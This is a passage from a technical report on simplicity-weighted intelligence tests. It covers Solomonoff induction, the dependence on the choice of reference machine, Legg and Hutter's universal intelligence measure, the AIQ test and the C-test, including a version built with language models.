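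Writing the rules in Python gives yet another order. Doubling takes four characters (`2**n`), and the remainder trick for repeating the block takes six (`2**n%7`). A compact formula for the adding rule, `n*n+n+2>>1`, takes ten, so the repeating rule moves from last place to second. The weights also depend on how many bits each character takes. At eight bits per character, doubling is 16 bits shorter than repeating and gets 65,536 times the weight. At four bits per character, the ratio is only 256. Both codes put the rules in the same order, but a solver using the eight-bit code would lose about twice as many bits if the repeating rule turned out to be right.

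Researchers who try simplicity weighting in practice have to settle all of this somehow. Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, had GPT-4 propose six rules in English for puzzles from Mini-ARC, a version of ARC-AGI-1 with small grids. They measured each rule's length L in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and multiplied the rule's accuracy on the examples by

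1 − (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

where L_min and L_max are the shortest and longest lengths among the proposals. They found that this spread probability more evenly than a standard Bayesian average that started with equal weights.

The formula differs greatly from Solomonoff's. With lengths of 8, 9 and 12 and perfect accuracy, the three rules for "1, 2, 4" would get 0.57, 0.43 and 0. The longest proposal always gets zero, even if it is the only one that fits. Adding a useless fourth proposal of length 100 would leave the original three with about a third each. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses the universality of Solomonoff's and depends on the rules the language model proposes.

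### What a preference for short programs could mean

A tester may reward short programs in the belief that simple rules are more likely to be true. Another may treat simplicity only as a convention, stated in the instructions so that every solver has the same goal. A third may consider a preference for simple rules part of the ability being measured, so that a solver without it deserves a lower score. A good argument for one of these positions may not support another.

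### The convergence bound

The main argument for Solomonoff's method is that its total prediction error stays bounded on data from any computable source, including sources that involve chance. Solomonoff proved this in 1978, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) recounts.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof of a similar bound for the logarithmic score. The universal prior amounts to a weighted average of many predictors. If one of them has weight w, the average assigns every series at least w times the probability that this predictor assigns it. The average's total logarithmic loss is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits more than the predictor's, however long the series runs.

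Suppose an 8-bit program prints an endless series of zeros and ones. A predictor that knows the program loses nothing, so Solomonoff's method loses at most 8 bits in total. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct next digit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most eight times. After the last time, the method always favours the right digit.

The guarantee does not show that simple rules are more likely to be true, because the same proof works for any weights fixed in advance. If the repeating rule had the largest weight, the method would learn repetition sooner and doubling later, but it would still learn both. Sterkenburg, who had made a similar case in 2016, concludes that the method succeeds because it gives some weight to every computable source, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds to this explanation. The argument from convergence to simplicity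 looks circular to critics because the method is sure to do well only if the data come from a source it gave weight to from the start. Since the theorem assumes this, it can't be used to decide which sources should get weight.

Any prior over programs must weakly favour short ones. There are infinitely many programs, and their weights cannot add up to more than one, so the total weight of all programs of a given length must shrink towards zero as the length grows. A 12-bit rule can still outrank an 8-bit one, and a test on "1, 2, 4" depends on that sort of comparison.

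### The invariance theorem and a rigged machine

The usual reply to worries about the choice of language is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where K is the Kolmogorov complexity on each machine. The proof is simple. V can run U's programs with the help of an interpreter, and the interpreter adds the same number of bits whichever program it runs. The same works in the other direction.

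The constant c is negligible compared with the complexity of a very long and irregular series, but not compared with that of "1, 2, 4". A difference of one bit was enough to reverse the order of Ann and Bob, and a real interpreter usually takes far more than one bit. Sterkenburg points out that the order of choices matters. If we fix two machines and then let the series grow, the two complexities per symbol converge. If we fix the series first, we can pick machines that make the gap between the complexities as large as we like. A test writer is in the second situation because the items have a fixed length.

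A machine that exploits this is easy to build. Suppose a machine V checks whether its program begins with twenty ones. If it does, V passes the remaining bits to an ordinary universal machine U. Otherwise, V prints 1, 2, 4, 1000. V is universal because it can run any program that U can, with twenty extra bits added at the start. But only about one random program in a million begins with twenty ones, so V's universal prior assigns a probability of almost 1 to 1000 following 1, 2, 4.

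The convergence bound still holds for V. If doubling takes 8 bits on U, it takes 28 on V, so V's predictor loses at most 28 bits on the doubling series. Almost all of that loss comes on the fourth term, the only one the test scores.

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter warned about bad universal priors in 2015. According to the summary in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026), they showed that a universal prior can distribute its probability in any way over series of a given finite length. Universality alone therefore does not limit how an examiner scores a short item.

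Neth examines the reply that differences between universal priors disappear as data accumulate. Once normalized into proper probabilities, all universal priors do almost surely come to agree. Since nobody can compute these priors, defenders also say that people can use computable approximations. Neth objects that the two replies conflict. Every computable approximation gives zero probability to some computable series, and another approximation may give that same series a positive probability. Two approximations may therefore disagree forever, and more evidence can even drive them further apart. A tester needs a computable answer key for a finite series, so long-run agreement does not help in either case.

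### Grue and free lunches

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman had already made the point about language in 1955 with the word "grue". An emerald is grue if somebody has observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but the next one should be green under one rule and blue under the other. English speakers find green simpler, but someone whose language has "grue" as a basic word, along with a matching word for things that are blue if observed and green if not, would need to mention observation to define green.

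Neth gives a version of the grue problem that uses programs. After ten zeros, most people expect another zero, and in Python the program for endless zeros is shorter than the one for ten zeros followed by ones. On a machine Neth calls "gruesome", the program for ten zeros followed by ones is shorter. Measuring simplicity by program length therefore replaces the question of why green is simpler than grue with why Python is better than the gruesome machine.

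No-free-lunch theorems lead to a more general objection. Ebtekar and colleagues consider functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return another number in that range. Suppose a hidden function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. There are 19^16 functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and they divide equally among the 19 possible outputs for 0. If all functions are equally likely to begin with, the three examples reveal nothing about the fourth. The obvious rule returns its input unchanged and gives 0. The rule

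x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19,

fits equally well and gives 9.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the past success of simple rules cannot justify a preference for simplicity unless the learner already has some preference. They apply the same counting argument to whole problems. If every possible sequence of problems is equally likely, solving any number of them gives no information about the next. In their evolutionary example, creatures are born with every possible function in equal numbers, and only those that answer correctly survive each day. After three days, the survivors all answer correctly for 4, 8 and 11, but they do no better than chance on the fourth day.

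The theorem is a limited concern for testers, because no exam draws its items uniformly from all possible functions. Nobody could score above chance on such an exam. Any generator that produces short programs is already sampling from a different distribution. The theorem shows that a solver needs some bias to succeed, but which bias works depends on the generator.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning and propose accessibility instead. They call all the information that a predictor already has its "information vantage point", and they measure a program's length on a computer that can look up anything in it. Someone who owns a copy of *Hamlet* can refer to the whole text in a few words. Someone who has never heard of it needs the text itself. Their main theorem says that another predictor can beat Solomonoff's method from a given vantage point by at most

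(information about the data that the rival's code adds to the vantage point) + (a constant).

So a rival that wins by 100 bits must contain nearly 100 bits of information about the answers that the vantage point lacks, and a short program cannot create that information from nothing.

Accessibility also explains why the polynomial feels like cheating. A solver could propose "return the input" after the first example, but nobody would propose the polynomial before seeing all three examples, because it has 4, 8 and 11 written into it. Most rival rules in this report have the same flaw.

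This answers Goodman better than an appeal to some natural machine does. But it makes simplicity depend on who is predicting, and it guarantees only that no accessible method will do much better, not that the short rule is true. An examiner who adopted it would have to choose which predictor to measure simplicity for, and might use a language model as the reference machine.

### Few rules or simple rules

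The counting bound from learning theory seems more promising, because it applies to finite data. *Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987) showed that any fast method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the observations also learns to predict.

In the textbook version, from Kearns and Vazirani's chapter *Occam's Razor* (1994), a rule can count as "nearly shortest" even if its length grows with the number of examples m, as long as it grows no faster than m^β for some β below 1. A table that stores the examples grows in proportion to m, so it does not qualify. The number of examples the guarantee needs grows without limit as β approaches 1.

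Like Chan and Cotterell's bound, the guarantee holds because there are few short rules. A rule that errs on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. If the learner chooses from H possible rules, the probability that at least one such rule fits is at most H(1 − ε)^m.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes this point in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). He lists all rules in some order and keeps only those whose serial number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime number no larger than the number of examples. For 200 examples, that leaves 46 rules, the third of which has a serial number with more than 2,000 digits. The probability that some rule with an error rate of 5% or more fits all 200 examples is at most 46 × 0.95^200, or less than 0.2%. The guarantee is strong even though these rules are very long programs.

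The example is not quite as damaging as it looks, because the serial numbers have short descriptions. A program that finds the rule with a given number and runs it would be fairly short, so the rules are not complex in Kolmogorov's sense. But 46 rules picked at random from the very long ones would give the same guarantee, as long as somebody picked them before seeing the data. A small set of rules fixed in advance can always count as simple in some language, since a language with these 46 built in could name any of them in six bits.

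In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), Daniel Herrmann formalised the objection by proving a theorem very similar to the original which, read in the same way, would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor" that favours complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that no hypothesis is the most complex when descriptions can be of any length. They also point out that a learner restricted to an arbitrary small set of hypotheses may leave out the hidden function. A learner that starts with the shortest programs and works upwards will eventually reach the hidden function without knowing anything about it beforehand.

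That is a good practical reason to search in order of length, but Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that the bound does not make simple hypotheses more credible. They quote Judea Pearl, whose 1978 analysis the Occam results built on: "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". Sterkenburg's *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2024) finds a limited argument for simplicity in the same theory. A simpler class of hypotheses has better guarantees, but only relative to the chosen class, so how far to simplify has to depend on prior knowledge.

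### Where simple outputs really are common

Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis offered a different kind of defence in 2018, arguing that many processes that turn inputs into outputs are strongly biased towards simple outputs when the inputs are random.

Part of the reason is another counting argument. Suppose a simple process produces an output with probability 1/32. At most 32 outputs can be that likely, so given a description of the process, five bits are enough to identify this one. The output is therefore simple too. In general, an output with probability P has complexity at most about log₂(1/P) bits plus the complexity of the process. The converse does not hold, because many simple outputs may be rare.

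Unlike the convergence bound, this argument supports the claim that simple rules are more likely to be true, at least for data that come from a simple process with random inputs. Whether a given part of the world works like that is an empirical question. The argument has little relevance to a test whose designers write each puzzle by hand, because a puzzle designer is not a simple process with random inputs.

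Neural networks show a similar bias. Sterkenburg discusses work by Chris Mingard and others, who filled a network with random parameter values and looked at which true-or-false functions it computed. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, which they estimated with a standard compression algorithm. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but warns against treating one compression algorithm as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studies networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and store each parameter with limited precision. Musat proves that the smallest total size of the parameters needed to compute a function grows in step with K/log₂K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. Developers routinely penalize large parameters during training, so in principle they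 also penalize long programs. However, the link to Solomonoff's prior holds only for the best possible result of such training. Musat also names dependence on the programming language as the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory.

### Simplicity as an announced convention

The examiner can avoid most of these difficulties by making simple rules common. If the generator feeds coin tosses to a published machine and keeps the programs that print 1, 2, 4, then doubling actually accounts for 64% of the items in our example, and anyone can check this by running the generator. Solomonoff's forecast is then an ordinary calculation with known odds. Sterkenburg suggests that the most natural way to read Solomonoff's assumption is that a machine with random input produced the data, which is true by construction in such a test.

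Simple rules are more likely to be true here only because of how the generator works. A good solver uses the published probabilities, whichever rules they make more likely. If the examiner announced that half of all items repeat a block, the best next term after "1, 2, 4" would be 1.

Publishing the machine also solves the problems of grue and rigged machines. A solver who knows that the examiner uses V should answer 1000. A test based on V would be fair, but it would mostly check whether the solver had read that the test uses V.

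The test's designers must tell solvers the language, the number of bits for each symbol, any limit on running time and how quickly the weights fall with length. If solvers are told only to "prefer the simplest rule", they can disagree about which language to measure simplicity in. Chess also has arbitrary rules and still separates good players from bad ones, so a test of this kind can be useful even if few people would call it natural.

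An examiner who wants to subtract the loss due to ambiguity also has to compute the ideal forecast, which means running every program that might fit. This is easy for programs of up to 12 bits, since there are only 8,190 such strings. There are about two trillion strings of up to 40 bits, and running all those of up to 100 bits is infeasible. On longer items the examiner can still compare the solvers' logarithmic scores, because these require only the hidden function's actual output. But without the ideal forecast, the scale has no fixed top or zero, and nobody can say how close the best solver comes to the ideal.

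If a test's generator is published, a developer could train a model on its output. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a similar experiment, in which Jordi Grau-Moya and others trained a neural network on the output of random programs so that it learned to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. Training on a test's generator is a form of contamination, although learning the generator's odds is legitimate when the test's instructions include them.

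### Simplicity as the ability itself

Prediction requires some preference among the rules that fit the data, since the no-free-lunch theorems show that a solver with no preference does no better than chance. The convergence bound shows that a preference for short programs, together with unlimited computing power, is enough to learn any computable pattern eventually. This is a decent argument for treating that preference as one ingredient of general intelligence, and the same reasoning underlies tests that weight whole tasks by their simplicity.

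But a preference for simple functions is a poor measure of capability, because a network with random parameters has it before learning anything. People don't reliably show it. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people about which rules seemed more plausible as explanations. They found no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas people preferred longer ones. A tester therefore can't assume that the rule people think is best will be the one with the shortest program. The study doesn't show that people are bad at induction, since the participants were judging explanations rather than predicting a series.

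Finding a short program is much harder than preferring one. Ann may agree that short rules are best and still miss the remainder trick that shortens the repeating rule. Once the examiner has announced a language, a score based on program length measures how well the solver finds short programs, and the solver's preference among rules hardly matters.

No system can have the ability in full, because every computable predictor fails on some computable series. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963 by showing how to construct such a series one digit at a time. At each step, the predictor is given the digits so far and assigns a probability to the next digit being 1. If that probability is at least one half, the next digit is 0. Otherwise it is 1. The predictor therefore never gives the correct digit a probability above one half. The series is still computable, because a program that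 contains a copy of the predictor can print all of it.

An examiner with a copy of a solver could therefore always produce a series that the solver never learns, however capable it became. Such a series would be useless as a measure of intelligence because it is tailored to a single solver. For a predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal chances, Putnam's procedure produces an endless string of zeros.

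## Universal intelligence and the AIQ test: averaging over random programs

A series designed to defeat one predictor is no use for comparing solvers. An average over every computable task avoids this problem because it doesn't target any particular solver. Legg and Hutter proposed such an average as a definition of machine intelligence in *Universal Intelligence*. Their tasks are interactive. In each cycle, the agent chooses an action, and its environment, a program that the agent can't see, returns an observation and a reward. The environment is the hidden function, as in the games of ARC-AGI-3, but the agent only has to collect rewards and never has to state the function.

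One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head. If they are heavily biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess.

### An average over every environment

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

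where the sum covers all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there. Some environments run forever, so Legg and Hutter admit only those whose total reward cannot exceed 1. They rejected the usual solution, which is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, because it limits how far ahead an agent has any reason to plan. At a discount of 5% per cycle, the limit is about 20 cycles.

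An environment of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a small weight. A basic learner that keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it makes some progress in many simple environments. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. AIXI uses Solomonoff's method to predict the consequences of its actions and then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would do, because much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from the senses.

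The choice of reference machine can do more harm here than in prediction. A predictor with a bad prior makes only a limited number of extra errors because it sees the right answer every time, whereas an agent learns only about the actions it takes. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) put most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a fixed policy, such as always pressing left, and gives no reward ever again after any other action. With these weights, AIXI keeps pressing left unless it expects almost no further reward from doing so, so it never finds out whether another action would really end its rewards. Its score under ordinary weights can then be arbitrarily close to the minimum, while an agent that always presses left scores close to the maximum under Leike and Hutter's weights.

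### Weighting rules and weighting items

When a solver has seen "1, 2, 4", Solomonoff's weights determine how much it should trust each rule that fits. Legg and Hutter also use these weights to set how much each task contributes to the final score, so hard tasks count for very little. This is very different from a solver preferring short rules while working on a hard task.

Legg and Hutter averaged over many environments and gave simple ones more weight because they wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor, which can fail in any single case. Suppose a stranger offers you twenty $10 notes one at a time and hands over each one when you say yes. After twelve notes, the intelligent choice is to say yes to the thirteenth, even if the stranger secretly plans to shoot anyone who accepts it. A test can reward that choice only if it averages over many environments and simple ones are common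 enough for the razor to work.

But an examiner can justify Occam's razor without making long programs rare. Suppose every string of bits is a program, and the examiner picks a length from 1 to 100 bits uniformly at random, then a random program of that length. The 8-bit doubling program comes up with probability 1/100 × 1/256. The 9-bit program that adds 1, 2, 3 comes up half as often, and the 12-bit program that repeats the block comes up a sixteenth as often. If these are the only three programs that fit 1, 2, 4, their odds are 16 to 8 to 1, as under Solomonoff's weights, so the next number is still 8 with probability 0.64. Yet half of all items come from programs longer than 50 bits. Any particular short program is still more likely than any particular long one, because each length has the same total probability and there are more programs at longer lengths.

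### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turned the definition into a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test generates environments by tossing a coin for each bit of a program, as in Solomonoff's prior. A plain average of the agent's rewards over the sampled programs therefore has the right weights, without anyone having to calculate Kolmogorov complexities. The drawback is that the examiner has only an upper bound on each environment's complexity.

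The programs are in BF, a language by Urban Müller with eight commands, which move a pointer left or right along a row of cells, add or subtract one, read, write, and start or end a loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth command that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward followed by an observation. For example, the program `,..` reads one action and writes it as both the reward and the observation, so the agent earns the most by always choosing the action with the highest number.

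Legg and Veness discarded random programs that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle or lacked a command to read or write, and they removed pairs of commands that cancel out, such as `+-`. They also ran each program twice, once with the signs of all rewards reversed. An agent that acts at random therefore has an AIQ of zero, on a scale from −100 to 100.

They compared six agents:

- Random chooses every action by chance.
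- Freq tracks the average reward for each action and ignores its observations.
- Q(0) is a standard learning algorithm that does take observations into account.
- Q(λ) extends Q(0) by giving credit to earlier actions that led to a reward.
- HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, builds a model of the environment and uses it to plan.

With 100,000 cycles per program, the agents also ranked in this order from worst to best. In shorter runs, MC-AIXI lost its lead because its complex model takes longer to learn, while the others kept their order. MC-AIXI's score rose as Legg and Veness let it search further when planning. Enlarging its model seemed to stop helping beyond a certain size, although the error bars were too wide to be sure.

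AIQ does not penalize an agent for having the wrong theory of a program if the theory still recommends the right actions. Practising on the generator is also legitimate. Legg and Hutter had suggested letting agents train on sample environments before the test, which would also make the choice of reference machine less important for a very powerful agent. However, the same short programs can come up repeatedly, so an agent could benefit from remembering individual programs as well as from learning general patterns in the generator's programs.

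### How the average brings back a ceiling

Suppose a generator writes a program one symbol at a time and stops after each symbol with probability s. Program lengths then follow a geometric distribution, and programs longer than n symbols make up a share of

(1 − s)^n

of all items. When Legg and Veness generated 200,000 valid BF programs, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer. A geometric distribution with s = 5% gives about the same figure, although the real distribution differs somewhat because they had discarded many of the shortest programs. The table shows how quickly long programs disappear.

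| Chance of stopping after each symbol | Longer than 10 | Longer than 50 | Longer than 100 | Longer than 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 7.7% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 13% |

If s is 5%, an agent scores 99.4% of the maximum by earning the full reward on every program of up to 100 symbols and nothing on longer ones. An agent that does the same for programs of up to 200 symbols scores 99.996%. The second agent may be far more capable, but its score can be at most 0.6 percentage points higher. A sample of 10,000 programs would contain about 59 with more than 100 symbols and probably none with more than 200, so the test might miss part of this small difference.

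Better sampling reduces only the noise in the estimate. Legg and Veness ran fewer of the shortest programs and more of those with 20 to 40 symbols, where results varied more, but they then had to restore the original proportions when calculating the average. This makes the score for long programs more accurate without giving them more weight.

How soon the ceiling matters depends on the length distribution, which depends on how the language marks the end of a program. In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) considers languages in which one symbol marks the end. With 16 equally likely symbols, the probability s that a given symbol ends the program is 1/16. With 4,096, s is 1/4,096, and half of all programs are longer than about 2,800 symbols. Legg and Hutter's original weights decline more slowly than any geometric distribution. Hernández-Orallo notes that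 the average complexity under those weights is infinite, whereas a geometric distribution has an average length of 1/s, or 20 symbols when s is 5%. But the weights still have a finite total, so for any positive amount, however small, there is a length beyond which all the remaining programs together contribute less.

The calculation treats long programs as hard and short ones as easy, which is only roughly true. A short program can contain a cryptographic function that no feasible agent could learn, so real agents might get stuck well before they had solved everything up to 100 symbols. In other programs, the agent's actions don't affect the reward. With AIQ's reversed signs, these programs contribute zero to every agent's score on average, so the highest attainable AIQ is below 100. An agent close to that limit would appear to have more room to improve than it does.

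This also affects how people use the theoretical measure. Genewein and colleagues use it to describe a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI, and they say the first two should differ significantly in their Legg-Hutter scores. But one system could be far more capable than another even if their scores differ only in the third decimal place. Genewein and colleagues say they don't mean the score literally, and it can still rank systems, but the gap between two scores is a poor measure of the gap in ability.

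### Later results with AIQ

In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) repeated the original AIQ experiments. The simpler agents behaved much as Legg and Veness had found, but the values for MC-AIXI were different. Changing the number of available actions also had some effect on the results, which had not appeared to be the case in the original experiments. The test separated the agents, but only by small margins, and Vadinský suggests that its environments may not be complex enough. In *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), Vadinský nevertheless judged AIQ the most suitable practical test of intelligence for artificial systems.

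Newer learning algorithms don't seem to have raised the top scores much. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, compared classical Q-learning with two deep reinforcement learning methods, which use neural networks to choose actions. All three reached similar maximum scores with enough training, and differed widely only when training was short. Either a ceiling on the test or similar abilities among the three algorithms could explain this pattern, and the experiment doesn't show which. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, have since tried another deep learning method. These studies all tested reinforcement learning algorithms, so they don't show how a current language model would score.

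### Performance as a function of difficulty

To avoid averaging over tasks of different difficulty, Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, proposes plotting the share of tasks that an agent solves at each level of difficulty. Suppose one agent solves every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond, while another solves 80% of tasks at each level up to 20 and none beyond. If the levels are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first agent wins by 0.999 to 0.8. If all levels count equally, the second wins by 16 to 10. From the two curves, readers can see why the ranking changes and decide whether reliability on easy tasks matters more than the ability to solve harder ones.

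Difficulty here is not the complexity of the environment. Legg and Hutter had already described a very complex environment that always pays the maximum reward, whatever the agent does. Its program is long, but an agent can succeed there by doing nothing. Hernández-Orallo therefore defines a task's difficulty as the length of the shortest policy that performs acceptably:

h(μ) = min { L(π) : expected result of π on μ ≥ 1 − ε }

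where L(π) is the policy's length in bits and ε is a tolerance that the examiner chooses. Results run from 0 to 1. A task that every policy solves has a difficulty close to zero, and an impossible one has infinite difficulty, so neither kind takes up space in the interesting part of the curve.

With this definition, every level of difficulty can count equally without the total becoming infinite. An agent whose program is 80 bits long cannot perform acceptably on a task of difficulty 81, because the agent would then be an acceptable policy of 80 bits and the task's difficulty would be at most 80. The agent's curve therefore falls to zero after 80, so the area under it is finite. No single maximum applies to all agents, because a longer program may solve harder tasks. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 200 scores twice as much as one that stops at 100, rather than a fraction of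 a percent more.

For a language model, this limit is too high to matter. Ten billion parameters at four bits each make a program of 40 billion bits. Hernández-Orallo suggested in 2015 that tests could stop at a difficulty of about 200 bits, since searching through all policies of that length is infeasible without prior knowledge. But that cut-off would also impose a ceiling, and today's models have plenty of prior knowledge. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) has since plotted difficulty curves for twelve language models.

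The main drawback is that the examiner has to find the shortest acceptable policy, or one nearly as short, because any policy that works gives only an upper bound on the difficulty. The examiner also has to choose which tasks to include at each level, since infinitely many environments can share the same shortest solution. Hernández-Orallo proposes weighting them by 2^(−K(μ)) within each level. This weighting still depends on the reference machine, but easy tasks no longer outweigh difficult ones.

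AIQ avoids the search, so it can use programs of 30 or more symbols. Legg and Veness point out that the C-test, an earlier test with letter series, required running more than two trillion programs to establish the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. The C-test's designers did not need a separate search for the solution, though, because the program that generates a letter series is also the rule the solver has to find. Its length therefore measures both complexity and difficulty.

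## The C-test: items on which all short rules agree

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test (C for "comprehension") in 1998. Each item is a series of letters, and the solver has to give the next one. The test leaves out every series on which the short rules disagree, so the examiner does not have to decide how much credit each rival rule deserves, as an examiner using Solomonoff's weights would.

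### Letter series without close rivals

Programs in a minimal language generated the letter series in the C-test, and a search found the shortest program that printed each one. A series qualified only if it was what Hernández-Orallo calls "unquestionable", meaning that no program of similar length printed the same letters and then continued differently.

The series a, b, c, a qualifies because every short program that prints those four letters prints b next. The obvious program repeats the block a, b, c. A rule that prints a, b, c and then a, c, b also fits the four letters, but it presumably needs a longer program.

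The series a, b, b, c, c does not qualify because two rules of about equal length continue it differently. One prints the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times, so the next letter is c. The other prints a single a and then every later letter twice, so the next letter is d. Including the sixth letter in the series would rule out one of them.

By the same standard, "1, 2, 4" is a bad item, because the doubling rule and the adding rule were only one bit apart in the earlier example. Showing a fourth term, 8, eliminates both the adding rule and the repeating block.

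*Universal Intelligence* describes a slightly different requirement, in which one fitting rule must be much simpler than all the others. Hernández-Orallo's version allows several equally short rules as long as they give the same next letter. When there are several, a correct answer doesn't show which one the solver used.

People found items with higher measured difficulty harder, and their results correlated with their IQ test scores. These experiments were preliminary, and Hernández-Orallo notes that people solved very few items of difficulty 8 or higher.

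### Program length plus running time

The C-test measures difficulty with Kt, a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced in 1973:

Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p) }

The minimum is over all programs p that print x, where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits and τ(p) is the number of steps it takes. A 40-bit program that takes 1,024 steps totals 40 + 10 = 50 bits. A 45-bit program that prints the same series in 16 steps totals 45 + 4 = 49 bits, so the faster program gives the lower total for Kt even though it is longer.

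We can use the sum to estimate how long a blind search would take. In round k, Levin's universal search runs every program of l bits for 2^(k−l) steps and checks whether any of them has printed the series. Short programs therefore get more time than long ones. The 40-bit program gets its 1,024 steps in round 50. If no program is the beginning of another, round k takes at most 2^k steps in total. The search therefore needs roughly 2^50 steps, or about a quadrillion, and each extra bit of Kt doubles that number.

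Kt is also computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity. Once the search has found a program that totals 50 bits, it has only finitely many combinations of length and running time with a lower total left to try.

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out that the invariance theorem carries over to Kt only for machines that can simulate each other in linear time. It also mentions the criticism that the C-test is static, since nothing the solver does affects what comes next. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) later designed interactive tests that adapt to the solver's level and include series prediction as a special case.

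### English sentences as programs

In October 2026, Hernández-Orallo released C-test ONE, which replaces the minimal language with a language model. The programs are English descriptions, such as "the weekdays backwards", and the model runs each one by reasoning in writing until it reaches the answer. A list of English kings would take a long program in the original language, but the model can retrieve it from a description of a few words.

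The main reference machine is Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba. The cost of a description s is

c(s) = −Σ log₂ P(sᵢ | everything before it)

where P is the probability that the model gives to each token sᵢ. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 costs ten, so a description is cheap if it consists of words that the model expects.

This makes simplicity relative to human language and culture, which Hernández-Orallo considers an advantage. Solvers never see the complexity values assigned to the rules, but they don't need to, provided that all the short rules really do give the same answer.

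#### Writing and checking a rule

Another model, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, writes the rules. For each item it receives a theme, a number of facts to retrieve and a number of transformations to apply. One of its rules alternates between Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week, so the series begins

1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday, …

Each list starts again when it runs out. The third and fourth tastes are salty and bitter, and the fifth, umami, first appears as the fourteenth term. The next four terms are friday, 3 stars, sweet and saturday.

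Gemini then runs the rule in a separate context, using only the description. It does this in two rounds of three runs, and at least two runs in each round must produce the intended series. Of the 151 items in the battery, 107 passed this check.

#### Keeping out rivals

Gemini also writes several alternative wordings of each rule, and the rule's length in bits is that of the shortest wording that works. For the tastes item, this was 131.5 bits.

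It then writes up to six rivals for each of several series lengths, from 5 to at most 60 terms. Each rival must fit the terms shown and then depart from the intended series. The software adds three mechanical rivals that each list the terms shown. One then repeats the whole list, another repeats the last term, and the third continues with a constant.

A rival rule disqualifies an item if it is no longer than the intended rule plus a tolerance. The tolerance is the length of the shortest exception clause, which is 20.6 bits for Qwen3-14B. Without this limit, a rule like "doubling, but the fifth term is 1,000" would disqualify every doubling series.

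Showing more terms eliminates mechanical rivals because the lists they rely on get longer with each term, while the length of a rule stays the same. For the tastes item to pass, every rival had to take more than 152.1 bits. With five terms shown, the shortest rival took only 135.7 bits, so the item was questionable. With thirteen terms shown, the shortest took 165.0 bits and the item passed. In all, 71 items passed with some number of terms shown.

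#### Certification

The next step measures difficulty for a solver who can already see the start of the series. Qwen receives the terms shown and a hint, and must produce up to 20 further terms. The item's difficulty is the lowest value of

c(hint | terms shown) + log₂ τ

among the hints that work, where τ is the number of tokens that Qwen uses, including its reasoning. The hint can be empty, in which case it costs nothing.

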